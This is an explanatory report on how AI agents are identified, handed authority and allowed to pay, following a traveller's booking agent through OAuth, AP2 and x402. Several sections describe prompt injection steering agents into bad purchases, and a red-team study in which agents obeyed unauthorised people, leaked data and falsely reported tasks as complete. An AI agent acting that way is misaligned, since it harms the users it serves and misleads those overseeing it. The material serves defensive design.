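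A shared registry might help identify agents. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, backs an Agent Name Service based on those domains, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Such a name could help Ana's side confirm that the selling agent belongs to the airline, although a fraudster could still register a domain that looks like the airline's.

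A decentralised identifier needs no issuer. The agent's software generates a pair of keys and derives the identifier from the public one. Anyone can look up the identifier, often through a blockchain, to find a document that lists the public key and ways to reach the agent. The agent proves that it controls the identifier by signing with the private key.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits agents better than a central registrar, because operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. An auditor or a company can attach credentials to the identifier, but nobody vouches for the identifier itself. From the identifier alone, the airline can tell only that the same keyholder has come back.

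### Cheap names and reputation

A dishonest keyholder has no reason to come back under the same name. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. One person could then run many agents that appear to be independent, which is known as a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues describe a real case in which one man generated songs, streamed them through many fake accounts and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. In an agent market, one person's agents could rate each other highly and fake a trading history, much as some wallets using x402 paid themselves.

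Ratings deter cheating only when a ruined name costs the cheat more than the fraud brings in. Suppose a hotel agent can gain G by taking a payment and delivering nothing. Its established name would earn it E in future, a fresh name would earn N, and a fresh identity costs C. If it cheats and starts again, it comes out ahead whenever

G > E − N + C

Suppose the agent can take $700 from Ana by cheating her. Its good name is worth $5,000, a new name is worth $1,000, and a new identity is free. Cheating would cost it the $4,000 difference between the two names, so it has a strong reason to behave. But if customers treat newcomers just like established sellers, a new name is worth as much as the old one, and only the cost of a new identity protects Ana. When that cost is a few cents, the agent can rob one customer after another under different names.

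A market can raise C by demanding a deposit, or lower N by giving newcomers less trust, but either measure also burdens honest newcomers. Identity binding can avoid this burden. If Ana has twenty agents, a market could keep a single record for all of them without publishing her name. Someone with stolen identities or a supply of shell companies could still cheat, but it would cost them more.

Ramil and colleagues warn that an operator could build a strong reputation with one model and then secretly switch to a malicious one. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what its registered model should do, which should catch a crude switch. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input. Any such test therefore has to tolerate some variation, and a model that cheats one customer in a thousand might well pass it.

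### NIST's project

The best-known official effort on agent identity in the United States is a possible National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project to apply existing identity standards to agents, starting with companies' own. NIST asked for comments on it in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise some of the same questions as Ana's case. They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to connect it to a human identity. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE and OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens. NIST intends to produce a practical guide with examples built from commercial products.

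Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control them. They exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", but say later stages could cover public-facing agents or those that belong to individuals. Starting inside organisations is sensible because the standards already work there, but it leaves out most agents in an open market, including Ana's flight agent, which is an outsider to the airline.

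The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November NIST talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that drew on those responses, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish later who did what. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to deal with, because a business has little or no control over their identity and may not be able to tell them from humans. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

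On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. The second post in the blog series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. However, the draft project description was still to come in November, according to the centre's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for "Super Intelligence"). NIST has so far produced useful advice for companies but has not demonstrated how to identify a stranger's agent.

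Companies broadly agree that agents should have unique identities that others can verify. The Technology Policy Institute reports that several firms, including Okta and Cloudflare, supported this in response to a separate NIST request about agent security. But Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (passwords for software, which work for anyone who has a copy).

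### Who has to do what

At a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes contributed to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle, traceable identity, is that an agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that cover only specified powers, expire, and can't be transferred. Counterparties could then check who they are dealing with, investigators could trace actions to an agent, and someone could intervene when it malfunctions.

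The principle gives duties to each company behind an agent:

- The model's developer should supply verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities. It should also announce major changes, so that others know to check the agent again.
- The agent's developer should build the systems that issue credentials and let the agent prove who authorised it and for what.
- The deployer, which in Ana's case is her agent's operator, should set identity rules to suit the agent's work and keep its credentials up to date.
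- The cloud platform should tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that they don't work outside it.

If Ana's agent keeps running after she logs out, these companies also need a policy on whether its credentials expire, transfer or require her approval again.

This division would address the overnight model change, because the developer's announcement would prompt a new check of Ana's agent. But the division is guidance with no legal force, and it assigns no duty to the airline, the party that receives the agent. If the airline never checks credentials, or accepts any agent that can pay, the other parties have less reason to maintain them.

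### Agents without a label

All these schemes assume that an agent identifies itself. Ana's agent might instead work in her browser, where she is already logged in to the airline's website. In *Know Your Agent*, a guide for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that the airline may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as from Ana. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes suggest that a machine is clicking, but it can't reliably show whether Ana asked the machine to act. Dishonest agents have a strong incentive to go unlabelled, and honest ones may also do so for convenience.

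Loosemore replies that the airline should check credentials when an agent offers them, and otherwise limit the action itself. It can cap spending, ask Ana to confirm anything unusual, send her a receipt and give her a way to undo the purchase. It should also treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, and no longer as proof that a person pressed the button.

These safeguards work whether a person or an agent is clicking, which makes them the more dependable half of Loosemore's advice. But they don't show which of the two it was. If Ana later says that her agent bought the ticket against her instructions, the airline may be unable to tell whether an agent was involved. Frequent confirmations also lose their value because, as NIST warns, people start to approve them without reading.

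Businesses could encourage more agents to identify themselves by offering them better service. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with faster responses and fewer limits than ordinary web pages. They expect this incentive to weaken as agents get better at using pages designed for people, so businesses that want to identify agent traffic may need to offer such channels soon.

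### What an identifier gives away

An airline that can recognise Ana's agent may learn more about Ana than she meant to tell it. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary record of visits to airline websites would reveal none of this. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a data broker could combine what the agent told the airline, the hotel and the insurer to work out what the traveller was trying to do and what they could afford.

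Chan and colleagues add that people who lose their anonymity may face threats to their safety or hesitate to report wrongdoing. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

Defenders of identification can reply that it need not be public. The operator could give Ana's agent a different identifier for each company, and an intermediary could confirm that the agent using them acts for a real person. The airline would still recognise a returning customer, but it couldn't easily match its records with the hotel's.

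The separation that provides this protection would also hide a dishonest agent. If an agent defrauds a hotel under one identifier and approaches the airline under another, the airline won't know about the fraud. The intermediary could link the two identifiers and warn the airline without giving a name, but it would then hold the record that Flanagan worries about, and a single break-in could expose everyone in it. The airline has little need of such a system for a $640 ticket that Ana has already paid for. The system is easier to justify for agents that take strangers' money before they deliver anything.

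How well the arrangement protects Ana also depends on who can make the intermediary reveal a name, and on what grounds, which Chan and colleagues leave open. If a complaint about a lapsed booking is enough, she has very little protection.

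## How authority passes from a person to a chain of agents

Even if the airline can identify Ana's flight agent, it still has to find out whether Ana authorized the agent to buy a ticket for her. The simplest way for her to do that is to give the agent her login. The agent then impersonates her, which means the airline's systems treat it as Ana and it can do anything she could do on the site, such as change her saved address or spend her air miles. With delegation, the agent instead has its own identity, and its access token names both Ana and the agent.

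Jones, Nadalin and colleagues draw this distinction in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020. They note that an impersonating agent need not have all of its principal's power. A token could name only Ana and still expire after an hour or work only once. But if the agent buys a ticket for the wrong week, the airline's log will show that Ana bought it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South reports that services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them. The paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

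Tobin South, the paper's lead editor, and other researchers had described a version of this earlier in the year. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that an outside party, such as the airline, should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The user creates a digital authorisation for one agent, and the service checks it. The researchers say this needn't differ much from letting a calendar app read your calendar.

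*Provable Authority* (2026) describes such proposals as extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with extra credentials for agents. Companies could therefore reuse software they already run, but they would also inherit OAuth's limits, which start to matter once Ana's agent hires another agent.

### OAuth token exchange, step by step

In OAuth, a person approves access at an authorization server, which then issues a token. Token exchange lets software trade a token it already has for one that suits the next service. The request includes a subject token, which represents the person the software would act for, and can include an actor token, which represents the software itself.

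Suppose Ana's operator runs an authorization server that the flight agent's company and the airline both trust. Her purchase could then go as follows:

1. Ana logs in and approves her budget. The server issues a token with Ana as the subject and a "may act" field that names her agent.
2. Her agent sends this back as the subject token, adds its own credential as the actor token, and asks for permission to buy one return flight for up to $900. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one, which Ana's agent passes to the flight agent.
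3. The flight agent sends the new token as its subject token, with its own credential as the actor token, and asks for a token that works at the airline.
4. The airline checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permission, and sells the ticket.

| | Ana's first token | Her agent's token | The flight agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Current actor | None | Ana's agent | The flight agent |
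| Earlier actor | None | None | Ana's agent |
| Where it works | The authorization server | The flight agent's company | The airline |
| Permission | Travel, up to $2,000 | One return flight, up to $900 | One return flight, up to $900 |

If the flight agent leaves out its actor token in step 3, the server can only issue an impersonation token. The standard also lets each service decide what its permissions mean, so the server and the airline would have to agree on how to write and enforce the $900 spending limit.

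The last token contains the whole chain, but the standard requires the airline to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. So even if the airline had blocked Ana's agent for abandoning reservations, it couldn't refuse this ticket just because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

Muruaga (2026) adds in *Bounded Agents* that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. The standard does not require the server to give the flight agent less authority than Ana's agent had. Whether the server does so depends on its own policy.

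### Narrower authority at each step

Scope attenuation is the rule that each step in a delegation chain may narrow the authority granted but never widen it. Muruaga applies the rule by taking the overlap between what the previous agent may do and what the next agent's role allows. In simplified form:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Rᵢ, and therefore Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₋₁

Here Aᵢ is the set of actions the agent at step i may take, and Rᵢ is the set its role allows. Suppose Ana's agent may book flights, hotels and insurance, and the flight agent's role covers flights and car hire. Only flights are in both sets, so the flight agent can't hire Ana a car, even though its company offers that to other customers. Each Aᵢ lies within the one before it, so the last agent in a chain has no power that Ana withheld. Prohibitions accumulate along the chain. If Ana forbids her agent to share her medical details, every later agent inherits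 the ban and can add its own.

With token exchange, only the authorization server can narrow a token. Other formats let whoever holds the token narrow it. With a macaroon, for example, Ana's agent could add the condition "flights only" to its own token and pass on the restricted copy without contacting a server. South explains that using a server makes it easier to control and cancel permissions but adds a delay at each step. According to *AIP* (2026), anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret that created it, so every company that can verify a macaroon can also forge one.

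*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how to check a chain in which each agent signs the grant it passes on. The check starts with the last grant, the flight agent's, which must have a valid signature from Ana's agent and fall within that agent's limits. It then moves back to the grant Ana's agent received, and so on to the original. If any grant is invalid, the request fails.

None of this shows that the first grant was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the scope of that grant, even if cryptography prevents later agents from widening it. If Ana asks for "a nice week in Lisbon" and her agent turns this into permission to spend $1,900 on flights, every later agent can stay within that permission and still leave her only $100 for a hotel.

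### How narrow grants can exceed a budget

Suppose Ana's agent hires five sub-agents and lets each spend up to $500. Each grant is narrower than the $2,000 her agent received, so each one obeys the rule. But if all five spend the full amount, the total is

5 × $500 = $2,500

The rule compares each sub-agent's authority with that of the agent that hired it, and ignores the other four. This matters for money but not for permission to read Ana's calendar, which doesn't run out when several agents use it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when there is only enough money left for one of them to use it.

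Even one sub-agent could overspend. Zhu and Wang point out that the dollar limit in *AIP* is a ceiling on each token, not a running balance, so another system has to add up the purchases. Knowles (2026) objects in *Comment on OAuth WG Recharter* that an agent can use a narrowed token repeatedly until it expires. Knowles, who runs a company in this field and has a related patent filing, proposes grants that disappear after one action. These would stop a sub-agent from spending its $500 twice, but five $500 grants would still add up to $2,500.

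Ana's agent could avoid this by dividing the money in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule that every agent in the chain must follow:

own spending + the sum of its sub-agents' budgets ≤ its own budget

The total can't exceed Ana's $2,000 if the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the budget above them, and each sub-agent, together with any agents it hires, stays within its own. Her agent's original plan just fits, with $900 for the flight, $1,000 for the hotel and up to $100 for insurance. The drawback is that money one agent doesn't spend can be unavailable to another. If the flight costs $640, the hotel agent can't use the other $260 unless the flight agent gives it back.

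A shared running balance solves that problem. All the sub-agents draw on a single account, so each purchase reduces what is left for the others. Five sub-agents could each have a $500 limit, but once four had spent their full $500, the account would decline the fifth's purchases. The account has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or two agents could both find the last $500 available and spend it. The system in *Provable Authority* reserves the amount against both the individual and the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

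The main drawback is that agents have to reach the account before they can buy anything. Suppose a network failure separates the flight agent from the hotel agent when $500 is left. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so if both keep buying, they may spend $1,000. Zhu and Wang prove that better software can't remove this problem. If both agents are to keep buying during the failure, someone must have divided the money between them beforehand, so one agent may again hold unspent money that the other needs but can't use.

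Lost messages can also lead agents to overspend. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a budget covers two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the pool. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments from a budget for two, although each step looked reasonable when it happened.

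Their solution is to keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of whether the payment happened. In plain words, their ledger has to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + in doubt + spent + written off = total budget

If nobody ever finds out whether a payment went through, the system treats the money as spent. This protects Ana's budget but could spoil her trip. If a $700 hotel payment is in doubt, her agent can't use that money for another room, even if the first hotel never received it.

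In Zhu and Wang's tests, which included deliberate crashes, repeated messages and late payments, the system never exceeded its budget. The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through a gateway that enforces the reservations. One company can arrange this much more easily than several that have never dealt with one another. An earlier study that Zhu and Wang cite documented 63 budget overruns in working systems.

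### Chains that cross company borders

South reports that OAuth already works well when an agent uses several tools within one trust domain, a set of systems where a single authority, such as a company's login service, controls access. Ana's trip involves at least three domains, run by her operator, the flight agent's company and the airline. According to *AIP*, each domain needs its own authorization server, and one domain can't verify another's tokens unless the companies have arranged it beforehand. Ana's token exchange relied on a server that everyone trusted, and that server is therefore the hardest part to provide.

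South describes one approach in which the flight agent would exchange a token from Ana's operator for one from the airline that still identified Ana and the software acting for her. South also describes a problem within companies, which is that OAuth assumes an agent acts for one person. If a finance chief's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel, it may reveal salaries that the chief is allowed to see but others in the channel are not.

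Two working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are working on parts of this problem. The OAuth group's new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), was approved in June and includes "complex delegation" for agents, including agents that act across several organisations. The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group works on how running software proves its identity.

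Much of what people cite as IETF work on agents is only a draft. Token exchange, by contrast, is a standard. The IETF reviewed it publicly and approved it for publication, although its official label is "Proposed Standard". Individuals can submit drafts, and a working group may later adopt one to work on, but the group can still change or drop it. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussion in the OAuth group does not make a proposal a standard.

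The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, a participant in the OAuth group, counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. He said agents need a more capable delegation mechanism than the current subject and actor fields. Another participant complained of seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem.

Several individual drafts are meant to fill gaps in token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking a chain as it grows. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actors. Kumar's draft (2026) covers narrowing authority through token exchange but leaves out payments and budget ledgers, so it would not stop Ana's five sub-agents from spending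 $2,500.

The WIMSE group has adopted one agent draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which now continues under another name. It explains how to combine existing standards and where they fall short, without defining a new protocol. It is further along than the individual drafts but is not yet a standard.

IETF minutes show that one speaker at WIMSE's July meeting described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that created them. If Ana's flight agent did this, the airline would think it was dealing with her own agent, so this is also impersonation. A participant replied that existing OAuth tools could help prevent such sharing, so the problem here may be more that companies don't use them.

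### Valid tokens and false instructions

Suppose the flight agent has a valid token but, while comparing fares, follows a prompt injection on a web page and picks an $880 ticket. The token names Ana and the flight agent, the signature is genuine, and $880 is within the limit, so the airline sells the ticket. The airline would see the same token if the agent had misread Ana's request or if a stranger had persuaded it to buy the ticket. The server issued the token before the agent chose a fare, so the token can't show why the agent chose this one.

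Better protection against theft would not solve this. Flanagan describes an existing standard, DPoP, that ties a token to a private key, so a thief needs both. But when a prompt injection misleads the flight agent, the request comes from the right software with the right key.

Muruaga recommends treating web pages, documents and messages from other agents as data that can never grant authority. A program outside the model would also compare each action with the task the user declared at the start. This could stop the flight agent from buying a hotel room but not from choosing a bad flight, because, as Muruaga acknowledges, the method can't establish whether a permitted action is the right one.

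Agents can also take orders from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open model.

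The agents often failed to treat their owner as the person they answered to. Some followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, and some disclosed sensitive information. Someone could also pose as an owner, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing the identity someone displays with authority the agent has verified. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, so an owner who relied on its reports could not have spotted the problem.

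The study looked for weaknesses, so its eleven main cases do not show how often agents fail. The researchers gave the agents unusual freedom, including the power to edit their own instructions. Some attacks failed, agents resisted some manipulation, and newer models may do better. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and an outside service would often have no reason to refuse the resulting request, because the agent's access is valid.

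Ana's operator could reduce the risk by having a separate program reject any change to her budget that she hasn't signed. That would protect the $2,000 limit, but not ordinary instructions such as "take the later flight", unless she signed those too. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay, apply the same idea to purchases.

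## How agents pay, and what a signed payment record proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, is a set of rules for writing and checking mandates. The current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Many accounts still describe the "intent" and "cart" mandates of the first version.

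AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, puts together the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant, here the airline, supplies the basket and the price.
- The credential provider, such as Ana's digital wallet, holds her payment details and releases them only for purchases she has authorised.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the airline.
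- The trusted surface is the screen where Ana reads a mandate and approves it.

One company can fill several roles, so Ana's operator might supply both the shopping agent and the trusted surface. But the trusted surface can't use a language model, and whoever checks a mandate must use ordinary code. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

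A mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, and contains the public key of the agent that may use it.

The airline receives the Checkout Mandate, the payment companies receive the Payment Mandate, and a hash of the basket links the two. This split helps Ana bargain because the airline doesn't need the open Payment Mandate, which contains her $900 limit. An airline that processes its own payments would see the limit, but only after setting the price of this ticket. It could still use the limit to price her next one.

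### Ana approves the basket

Suppose Ana's own agent buys the flight without hiring anyone. If she is there to approve the basket, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent chooses a $640 flight. The airline signs a description of the basket, including the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. Ana reads the details and approves them with her fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
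4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which checks that the mandate matches the basket it signed.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket and takes the money. The processor and the airline each sign a receipt.

By AP2's own account, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job, since Ana sees the final basket anyway. The protocol is more useful when she isn't there to check the basket herself.

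### The agent buys while Ana is away

Ana might want her agent to buy a plane ticket when the price falls, even if she is asleep. The agent first shows her its interpretation of her request. It then drafts open mandates that let it buy from any of three airlines for up to $900, and Ana approves them on the trusted surface.

When the agent finds a fare, the airline signs the basket as before. The agent writes closed mandates for that basket, signs them with its own key, and presents them together with the open mandates that Ana approved.

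| | Ana present | Ana absent |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana approves | One flight at $640 | Limits on a later purchase |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, once Ana approves | The agent |
| What the credential provider checks | The signature on the Payment Mandate | The signatures on both Payment Mandates, and that the price and payee are within Ana's limits |
| What the airline checks | That the Checkout Mandate matches its basket | The same, and that the basket is within Ana's limits |
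| What the payment processor checks | That the payment belongs to this basket | The same, and that it belongs to the open mandates |

If the airline can't tell whether a basket meets Ana's conditions, it can require her to come back and approve the purchase herself.

AP2 allows two ways to sign Ana's mandates. She can sign them herself, for any agent, using a digital credential issued by an organisation that the airline trusts. Or her operator can sign with its own key after she taps "approve". The operator's signature is simpler to set up but is weaker evidence, because if Ana later denies approving the purchase, the proof against her was signed by the company whose agent she is complaining about.

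### The records for a dispute

The purchase leaves four records: the two mandates and a receipt for each. Ana's agent and the airline can keep the Checkout Mandate and its receipt. Her agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor can keep the Payment Mandate and its receipt. In a dispute, someone recalculates the hashes to check that all four records belong to the same purchase and that nobody has altered them.

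Records that pass these checks show what the signer authorised, what the airline offered and what each company accepted. That would quickly settle some disputes, because the airline couldn't claim to have sold a different fare, and Ana would struggle to claim that she had set a limit of $500.

However, AP2 has no rules on how long anyone must keep the records, how to obtain them, or how to use them to settle a dispute. It also lacks an automated way to fetch a Checkout Mandate, although its designers think one would be very useful. Without the mandate, Ana's credential provider could confirm that she paid the airline $640 but not which week she was supposed to fly.

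### When the shopping agent hires another

In Ana's actual plan, her agent hires a flight agent. AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, though it describes this as conceptually possible.

If the open mandate names the key of Ana's agent, the flight agent can't sign a closed mandate that the airline would accept. Ana's agent could share its private key, but that would be impersonation again. Ana could approve a separate mandate for the flight agent, but she would need to know about that agent before she left, which she delegated to avoid.

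For now, it is probably best for the flight agent to find a fare and for Ana's agent to buy it. The signatures would all be valid, but the four records would leave out the agent that chose the flight. If the flight agent had recommended the wrong week, nothing in them would link the mistake to that agent.

### One mandate, two tickets

Suppose a prompt injection leads Ana's agent to use the same open mandates twice, for a $640 ticket from one airline and a $700 ticket from another. Both prices are under $900, and each airline sees valid mandates. To prevent this, AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed.

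The agent has to obey this rule, but it is also the party most likely to break it. AP2 deals with this by separating the language model from the signing key. Ordinary code should control the key and refuse to sign a second overlapping purchase, and the model should be unable to tamper with the receipts. This defends well against prompt injection, but it would not stop a dishonest operator, who controls the code, or a thief who has the key.

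The airlines can't enforce the rule because neither sees the other's sale. If both payments go through the same credential provider, it could enforce the rule by keeping a list of open mandates it has already honoured and refusing the second payment. Card networks and payment processors could do the same for the payments they handle. But AP2 allows these companies to reject overlapping mandates (they "may") without requiring it, so a credential provider that lets the second payment through still complies. And if Ana's mandate allows two cards from different providers, neither provider sees both payments.

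Mandates for repeated purchases are stricter in this respect. If Ana sets a total budget for a series of purchases, whoever checks the budget must add up what the agent has already spent. Requiring credential providers to do something similar for single purchases would close most of the gap.

The rule can also block an honest agent. If the airline's rejection gets lost, the agent has no receipt, so it can't use the mandate elsewhere and has to wait or wake Ana, even though nobody has sold her a ticket.

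### Paying by card

ChatGPT Wallet avoids the problem of the absent buyer because Ana has to approve every purchase. She adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

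The card network then issues a token, here a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card number, so neither can leak it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. Merchants remain responsible for delivery and returns.

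Card networks are building wider schemes for agents. American Express has one named Agentic Commerce Experiences, and called ChatGPT Wallet its first integration. The tokens work with merchants' existing checkouts, but fraud filters may still decline the purchase, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Many merchants tuned their filters to stop automated checkouts and now have to let some bots through. OpenAI asks merchants to recognise signed requests from its agents and is working with four fraud-prevention companies.

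Some merchants want to keep agents out. Constantin reports that United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, so Ana's agent would have to book her on another airline.

### Paying in digital currency

With x402, Ana's agent can pay a few cents for live fare data without asking her. The signed payment contains less information than an AP2 mandate. It lists the payer, the recipient, the amount, a time limit and a one-time code that prevents reuse, but not what the agent is buying. If the seller sends last week's fares, Ana can't use the signature to show that her agent asked for today's.

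AP2 and x402 can work together. AP2 doesn't depend on any particular payment method, and it includes sample code for an agent that buys through x402 while its user is away. The mandates would then record the purchase, but they wouldn't make the payment reversible.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares x402 with card payments. A card issuer checks the card and reserves the money, the merchant collects it later, and the customer can dispute the charge. An x402 payment has no dispute process and no issuer's guarantee.

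The seller's server should first ask the facilitator to verify the signed payment, then prepare the data, then ask the facilitator to transfer the money, and only then deliver the data. If the server delivers straight after verification, it may never get paid. Even when it follows this order, the buyer may pay and never get the data.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handle 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the researchers found 31 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Some let attackers get services free, and others let a customer pay and receive nothing. Theft of funds was rarer but did the most damage. The companies adopted fixes after the researchers told them, so the results may overstate the current danger. They still show that a valid signature from Ana's agent does not make a payment safe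 if the facilitator checking it makes mistakes.

| | ChatGPT Wallet | x402, exact payment |
|---|---|---|
| When the payment is final | After any dispute over the charge | As soon as the transfer settles |
| How Ana gets a refund | From the merchant, or through a card dispute if eligible | Only if the seller sends a new payment |
| Main fraud risk for the buyer | Approving a misleading offer | Paying and receiving nothing |
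| Main fraud risk for the seller | Disputed charges | Delivering before the money has moved |

Ana can do without a refund on two cents' worth of fare data, but she would be unwise to let her agent pay for a $700 hotel booking this way unless something like escrow protected the money.

So far, few people seem to face that choice. *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from the little-known tracker x402intel, links $32,900 of payments on Base to listed sellers in the 30 days to 12 October 2026. A third party counted $1.24 million across all facilitator traffic, but x402intel did not verify that figure. The $32,900 is a minimum because it excludes unlisted sellers, though it could include some sellers' tests of their own services. It is close to Ling and colleagues' minimum, which works out to about $20,000 per 30 days. Both minimums are far smaller than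 the value of agents' orders through Stripe's Link wallet.

Supply looks just as thin. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but they shared only 811 payment recipients. Only 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, about half still returned a payment request.

### A purchase that passes every check and is still wrong

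Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that users won't keep approving every purchase, and shouldn't, because an agent that always has to ask only makes checkout faster. OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The user would then approve an instruction, and the agent would decide what satisfies it.

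Wagman argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that current systems can verify only the first. In Wagman's example, a family gives an agent $5,000 for a holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

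AP2 might not prevent this. Suppose Ana's open mandates allow three airlines and a price of up to $900. Her agent is about to buy the $640 ticket when the selling agent offers another for $590, and her agent accepts. The cheaper ticket is non-refundable, doesn't include a checked bag and is for the wrong week.

The airline is on Ana's list, and its software confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket. The credential provider confirms that $590 is less than $900. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to the basket, and both receipts show success. If Ana complains, the records will help the airline by proving that her agent had permission to spend the money and that the airline sold exactly what it offered, but they don't settle who should bear the loss.

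Ana could have prevented this mistake with a more specific mandate. Version 0.2 lets her agent list acceptable products by identification number. If it had listed only flights in the right week, the airline would have had to reject the purchase. But the agent would have needed the numbers before Ana went to bed, and a cheap seat that appeared overnight wouldn't have been on the list. An agent can leave out the list so that it can buy such seats, but then the airline doesn't have to reject a flight in the wrong week.

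So Wagman is right about the gap, but part of it comes from the small number of conditions that AP2 can check so far. Wagman proposes that mandates should also record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and when the agent has to ask. Some of Ana's wishes would be much easier to add than others:

| What Ana wants | Can a mandate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Spend no more than $900 | Yes, in version 0.2 |
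| Fly from 10 to 17 May | Yes, if the agent lists the acceptable flights in advance |
| Buy nothing non-refundable without asking | With a new type of condition that the airline's software can check |
| Get a good price | Only roughly, through a lower limit |
| Take the flight she would have chosen | No |

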